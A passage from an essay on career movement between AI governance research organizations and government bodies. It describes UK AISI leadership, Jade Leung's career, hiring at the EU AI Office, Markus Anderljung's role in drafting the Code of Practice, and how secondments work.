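People also move from government to think tanks. GovAI's *John Lidiard* describes a Research Scholar who had been a senior adviser on digital technology policy in the British government and had helped AISI test whether people could misuse AI models. GovAI gained someone who knows how officials use such tests. His former department may see his departure as a loss, though he could presumably return to government.

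AISI's directors, however, have mostly come from inside government. Ilott was the founding director. His interim replacement, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and had worked in government since 2007. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in the summer of 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the arrival of Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute, and Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in various departments. By late November, both had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) as directors. A researcher who hopes to run AISI should probably plan to spend a long time in government first.

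The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has tried to influence this part of government from outside. *Futureproof*, its 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, recommended bringing more technical AI expertise into government. Two years later ministers created an institute for that purpose. The report probably deserves little of the credit, because by then ChatGPT had come out and many other people were asking for the same thing. But Jade Leung, who worked on the AI chapter, went on to help build the institute.

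### Jade Leung's path to Downing Street

Leung is the best example of someone who went from AI governance research to a senior post in the British government. She has a doctorate in AI governance. According to BusinessCloud, she co-founded GovAI and headed its research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, first as an adviser on governance and policy and then as governance lead (Tech.eu, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025).

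Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). But AISI announced that appointment only in spring 2024, in its *Fourth progress report*, so she may have begun in another role. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute.

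Her years at GovAI very likely helped her get the job at OpenAI, but she had helped to start GovAI rather than joining it as a junior researcher. She then spent about two years at OpenAI, one of the companies whose models AISI would test, and the government may have valued that experience more than anything she had published. She also became available just as Britain was setting up AISI, when there were few obvious candidates to lead its technical work. A research fellow at GovAI today would be joining a much more crowded field.

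Her record suggests that a British government career in AI can survive elections. She worked for AISI under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham, who come from two parties. An American as closely connected to a president would normally have left government when the president did.

Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new roles as vice-chair of AISI, security adviser to the AI Taskforce and part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She now advises the British government while belonging to an American think tank. GovAI's *Jade Leung* also listed her as a GovAI affiliate while she was the prime minister's adviser. The British government announced her current roles in a press release, whereas a similar overlap in the United States could prompt another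 letter from Senator Cruz.

### How the AI Office hires

The European Commission's AI Office applies the EU's AI Act to the companies behind general-purpose models. These models, such as the ones used in chatbots, can do many different tasks. Permanent Commission officials usually have to pass an EU-wide competition, which has a reputation for taking a year or more, and then find a department that will hire them. The AI Office has instead hired many of its specialists as contract agents, on fixed-term contracts that can total at most six years.

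When the office first advertised for technology specialists, in March 2024, it planned to interview in late spring and have people start in the autumn. That is about six months from the deadline to the start date, roughly as long as the wait for a GovAI summer fellowship. Research organizations therefore aren't clearly faster here either, at least compared with this kind of contract.

Applicants normally have to be citizens of an EU country and know two of the EU's official languages. Since Brexit, the citizenship rule has excluded most British researchers. National governments can also lend staff to the Commission as seconded national experts, whose home employers keep paying their salaries. Most of these experts come from public administrations, though the Commission can make an exception for staff of a nonprofit research organization. A researcher at a Brussels think tank will therefore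 usually find a contract post easier to get than a secondment.

Several organizations prepare people for such jobs. The Talos Fellowship trains Europeans in AI policy and places many of them at think tanks. The Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels and interface in Berlin employ researchers on European technology policy, and the Commission offers graduates five-month paid traineeships. Nobody seems to have counted how many people go from these organizations to the AI Office. As in Washington, the evidence that working or training at them leads to such jobs consists of scattered examples, and there are fewer examples in Europe.

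### Markus Anderljung and the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, but it gives little detail on how. The Commission arranged for a Code of Practice to supply that detail. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives companies a recognized way to show that they are obeying the law. The AI Office asked independent experts to lead the drafting, and hundreds of companies, researchers and other groups commented on the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, was one of the chairs. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair for the part on models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market.

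Anderljung had a formal role in writing the code without joining the Commission, while most outsiders can only send an official a memo and hope it has an effect. If he and the other experts had refused, the AI Office would have had to find replacements or write much more of the code itself while it was still hiring. His role comes closer to substituting for a government job than anything RAND did for President Biden's executive order, because nobody disputes that he was asked to help write the document.

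His personal influence is harder to judge. Many people worked on the code, and a vice-chair's name on the finished text doesn't show which provisions he changed. The Commission could also have found another qualified vice-chair. It kept the power to decide whether the code was good enough and to enforce the law behind it.

Unlike a Commission official, Anderljung could work on the code while on the staff of an organization that advises the companies it covers. GovAI advised AI companies on their safety frameworks in 2025, and for 2026 it planned research on how companies could comply with new laws, including the EU's. Someone who has helped to write the code is well placed to do that research. Outside drafters give the Commission expertise it would struggle to hire, but it has to accept that they have other commitments.

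Anderljung stayed at GovAI, so for him the research post was a substitute for a government job. It could still lead to one, because officials at the AI Office have now seen his work first-hand. Other GovAI staff have advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre on which models the AI Act covers, and they may also have made useful contacts. They would first need the right citizenship to use those contacts to get a job in Brussels.

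### What secondment changes

A think tank researcher seconded to a ministry can work there for a year before deciding whether to apply for a permanent job or return to her think tank. The ministry sees her work before it hires her, and if she returns, the think tank gains someone who knows how the ministry works.

A secondee gives up some freedom during the placement, because she takes instructions from the department's managers and can't publish what she learns in confidence. This is most awkward when the secondment is part-time. If she spends two days a week at a ministry and three at GovAI, she may learn at the ministry that a proposal she is supposed to be writing about at GovAI has been dropped, and be unable to say so.

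Secondments are also easier for some organizations than for others. The median think tank has 17 staff in the international survey that the Oxford careers service cites, so lending out one researcher takes away about 6% of its workforce. GovAI, with 40 staff and several donors, can spare someone more easily. If the think tank keeps paying the researcher, the department may get an expert cheaply, but it also faces the same questions about donors that Horizon's fellows faced in Washington.

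For someone in the first few years of her career, a secondment makes the choice between research and government much less important, if she can get one. It is less useful to someone who wants to lead government work. Ilott has led parts of Britain's AI work since 2023, and a secondee who started when he did on a two-year loan would have returned to her employer by now.
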